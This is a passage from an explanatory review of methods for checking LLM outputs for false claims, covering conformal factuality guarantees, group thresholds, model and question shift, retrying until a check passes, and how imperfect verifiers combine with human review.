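Some of MACI's advantage probably comes from combining three models' estimates, and it still deletes 70% of the claims at a 95% target. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, criticise the usual practice of counting an empty answer as a success. They recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question. At strict targets, many of the filtered answers in their tests were empty or useless.

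Chen and colleagues also found that a small entailment model scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Their generators and scorers had a reference text that contained the answer, so this result applies to checks against a source.

### Averages, groups and individual cases

The original guarantee holds on average across all outputs. In the medical test with an 80% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's method left 80% of all answers free of errors, but the rate was 84% for the questions least likely to produce false claims and 73% for those most likely to. A hospital that looked only at the average would not notice that the second group missed the target.

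Cherian and colleagues found a similar pattern in biographies. With one threshold for everyone, the error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views. Adjusting the threshold to page views kept the error rate steady by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. Even then, the researchers had to allow up to three false claims per biography to keep a useful amount of text.

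MACI sets a separate threshold for each group, such as each type of medical question, so its guarantee holds within each group. In the same test, it left between 79% and 80% of answers free of errors at every level of risk. Separate thresholds require more labelled outputs. With a 95% target, each group needs at least 19, so ten patient groups need at least 190, and many more to keep a single bad summary from setting a group's threshold. The user also has to choose the groups in advance. If the groups are medical specialties, the error rate among children could still be high even when the guarantee holds for every specialty.

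No method can give an exact guarantee for each individual patient or legal question without strong assumptions, as *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains. A physician reading a summary can know at most how often the method succeeds on similar summaries.

### When the model or the questions change

A threshold can stop working when the outputs no longer resemble the labelled examples. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons to expect this in practice: providers update their models, retrieval sources change, and users adapt their questions to earlier answers.

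To test what happens when the model changes, Chen and colleagues filtered Qwen3-4B's answers using a threshold set on GPT-4's claims, and compared the results with those from a threshold set on Qwen3-4B's own claims. With the GPT-4 threshold, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics and at strict targets. Some entailment scores still met the target, but only by discarding many more true claims, and they did not meet it consistently with other models.

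In another test, some of the true claims were replaced with plausible false ones. The results fell further below the target as more claims were replaced. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples restored the error rate but left many more answers empty. A user would also have to know in advance how common such errors will be.

Noh and colleagues set MACI's thresholds on medical questions that an agreement check rated as easy, then tested them on questions it rated as hard. The target was for 80% of answers to be free of errors, but only 65% to 77% were, depending on the risk group. They then reweighted the labelled examples to resemble the hard questions, using features such as answer length that need no new labels. This raised the range to between 75% and 84%, but two of the three groups were still below the target.

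Cherif tested thresholds set on some subjects on others, measuring performance by F1, which combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. Thresholds set on subjects with many errors reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such subjects but only 0.06 on commonsense questions, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.05. Most of that drop reflects how rare errors were among the commonsense answers, so it is weak evidence that the detector's scores got worse.

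Checks that rely more on labelled data may be worse affected by such changes. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of research on hallucination detection, concludes that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on familiar data but less portable.

### Retrying until the check passes

Many systems rerun the generator when a check flags its output. This helps if the next attempt is likely to be right. If the generator keeps making the same mistake, each retry is another chance for the check to miss it.

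Suppose the generator always gets the same 950 of 1,000 questions right and the other 50 wrong. The check is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes vary at random between attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 18 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 34 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 45 | 4.5% |
| No limit | 50 | 5.0% |

With unlimited attempts, the check achieves nothing, even though every answer the user sees has passed it. Real generators correct some of their mistakes, so this case is extreme, but measurements show the same tendency.

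In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-examine solutions to maths problems that an automatic verifier had passed. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the generator needed to produce both a pass and a failure. In the harder groups, all the earlier attempts had failed. The table shows the share of passed solutions that each judge considered wrong.

| Attempts needed | Human experts | DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
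|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

According to the experts, almost half of the solutions that passed after five to eight attempts were wrong. Some of these may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which Rao and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the paper. The two language models found far fewer errors than the experts did, so a user who audits with another model may badly underestimate how many solutions are wrong.

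Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming tasks. They used a benchmark's original tests as the quick check and a much larger set of tests as the strong verifier. For one benchmark, they generated at least 200 solutions per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Weaker models wrote more of these flawed solutions, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried.

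The researchers then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was treated as free. When the penalty was greater than 1, the best number for some weak models was zero. The models are old, but the reasoning applies to any check that misses some errors. A user can limit the damage by recording the number of attempts and escalating any output that took several attempts to pass.

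### Better than no check, or false assurance?

The first table shows why an imperfect check is useful. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who reads the 230 flagged outputs will see 40 of the 50 wrong ones, compared with about 12 if the reviewer read 230 outputs chosen at random.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises a wrong output when they see it. Reviewers often don't, and even specialists missed many planted errors in the DeepFact study. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the errors they read. The result then depends on what the reviewer would have done without the check:

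| Practice | Outputs read | Wrong outputs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No check, no review | 0 | 50 |
| Check, then review of flagged outputs | 230 | 22 |
| No check, review of everything | 1,000 | 15 |

The check is a clear improvement for an organisation that reviews nothing. For one that already reviews everything, as the Groningen hospital does, it saves 770 readings but lets through seven more errors. To match a full review, the reviewer would have to catch 87.5% of the errors among the flagged outputs. Flags might make a reviewer more alert, but here five in six would be false alarms, which could make the reviewer less alert. Evidence seems to help reviewers, since the DeepFact specialists did much better after reviewing an agent's verdicts and sources.

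The Groningen study doesn't show how physicians would treat flags, because its clinicians judged every summary without seeing any. Cleanlab's accuracy figures come from benchmarks, not from its customers' work. In one example of live use, reported by Kim and colleagues, the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 ran an automated reference checker on submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations. The organisers reported a significant rate of false alarms, so rejecting papers on unconfirmed flags would have punished innocent authors.

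The argument against imperfect checks is that people stop looking for errors once an output passes, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did after ChatGPT described a case it had invented as real. An organisation can make a similar mistake by measuring its error rate with the same check it is trying to evaluate.

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that answered school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini judged the answers without seeing the solutions, and a larger model replaced those it rejected. The researchers then retrained the small model on the replacements, which made it worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds of training, while GPT-4o mini's estimate stayed near 3%. The researchers ran the training only once, but random variation is unlikely to explain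 so large a gap.

They also confirmed that a stronger generator's errors are harder to catch. Without retraining, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. If an upgrade halves the generator's error rate but doubles the share of errors the checker accepts, just as many wrong outputs get through.

Stronger verifiers missed far fewer wrong answers. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted only 5% to 9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so nearly half of the questions went to the expensive model.

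A user can estimate how often passed outputs are wrong by having a strong verifier examine a random sample of them, as in the audits that Kiyani and colleagues use. If an audit of 300 passed outputs finds no errors, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below the hospital's limit of 0.5%, physicians would have to examine about 600 passed summaries without finding an error, and repeat the audit whenever the model changes.
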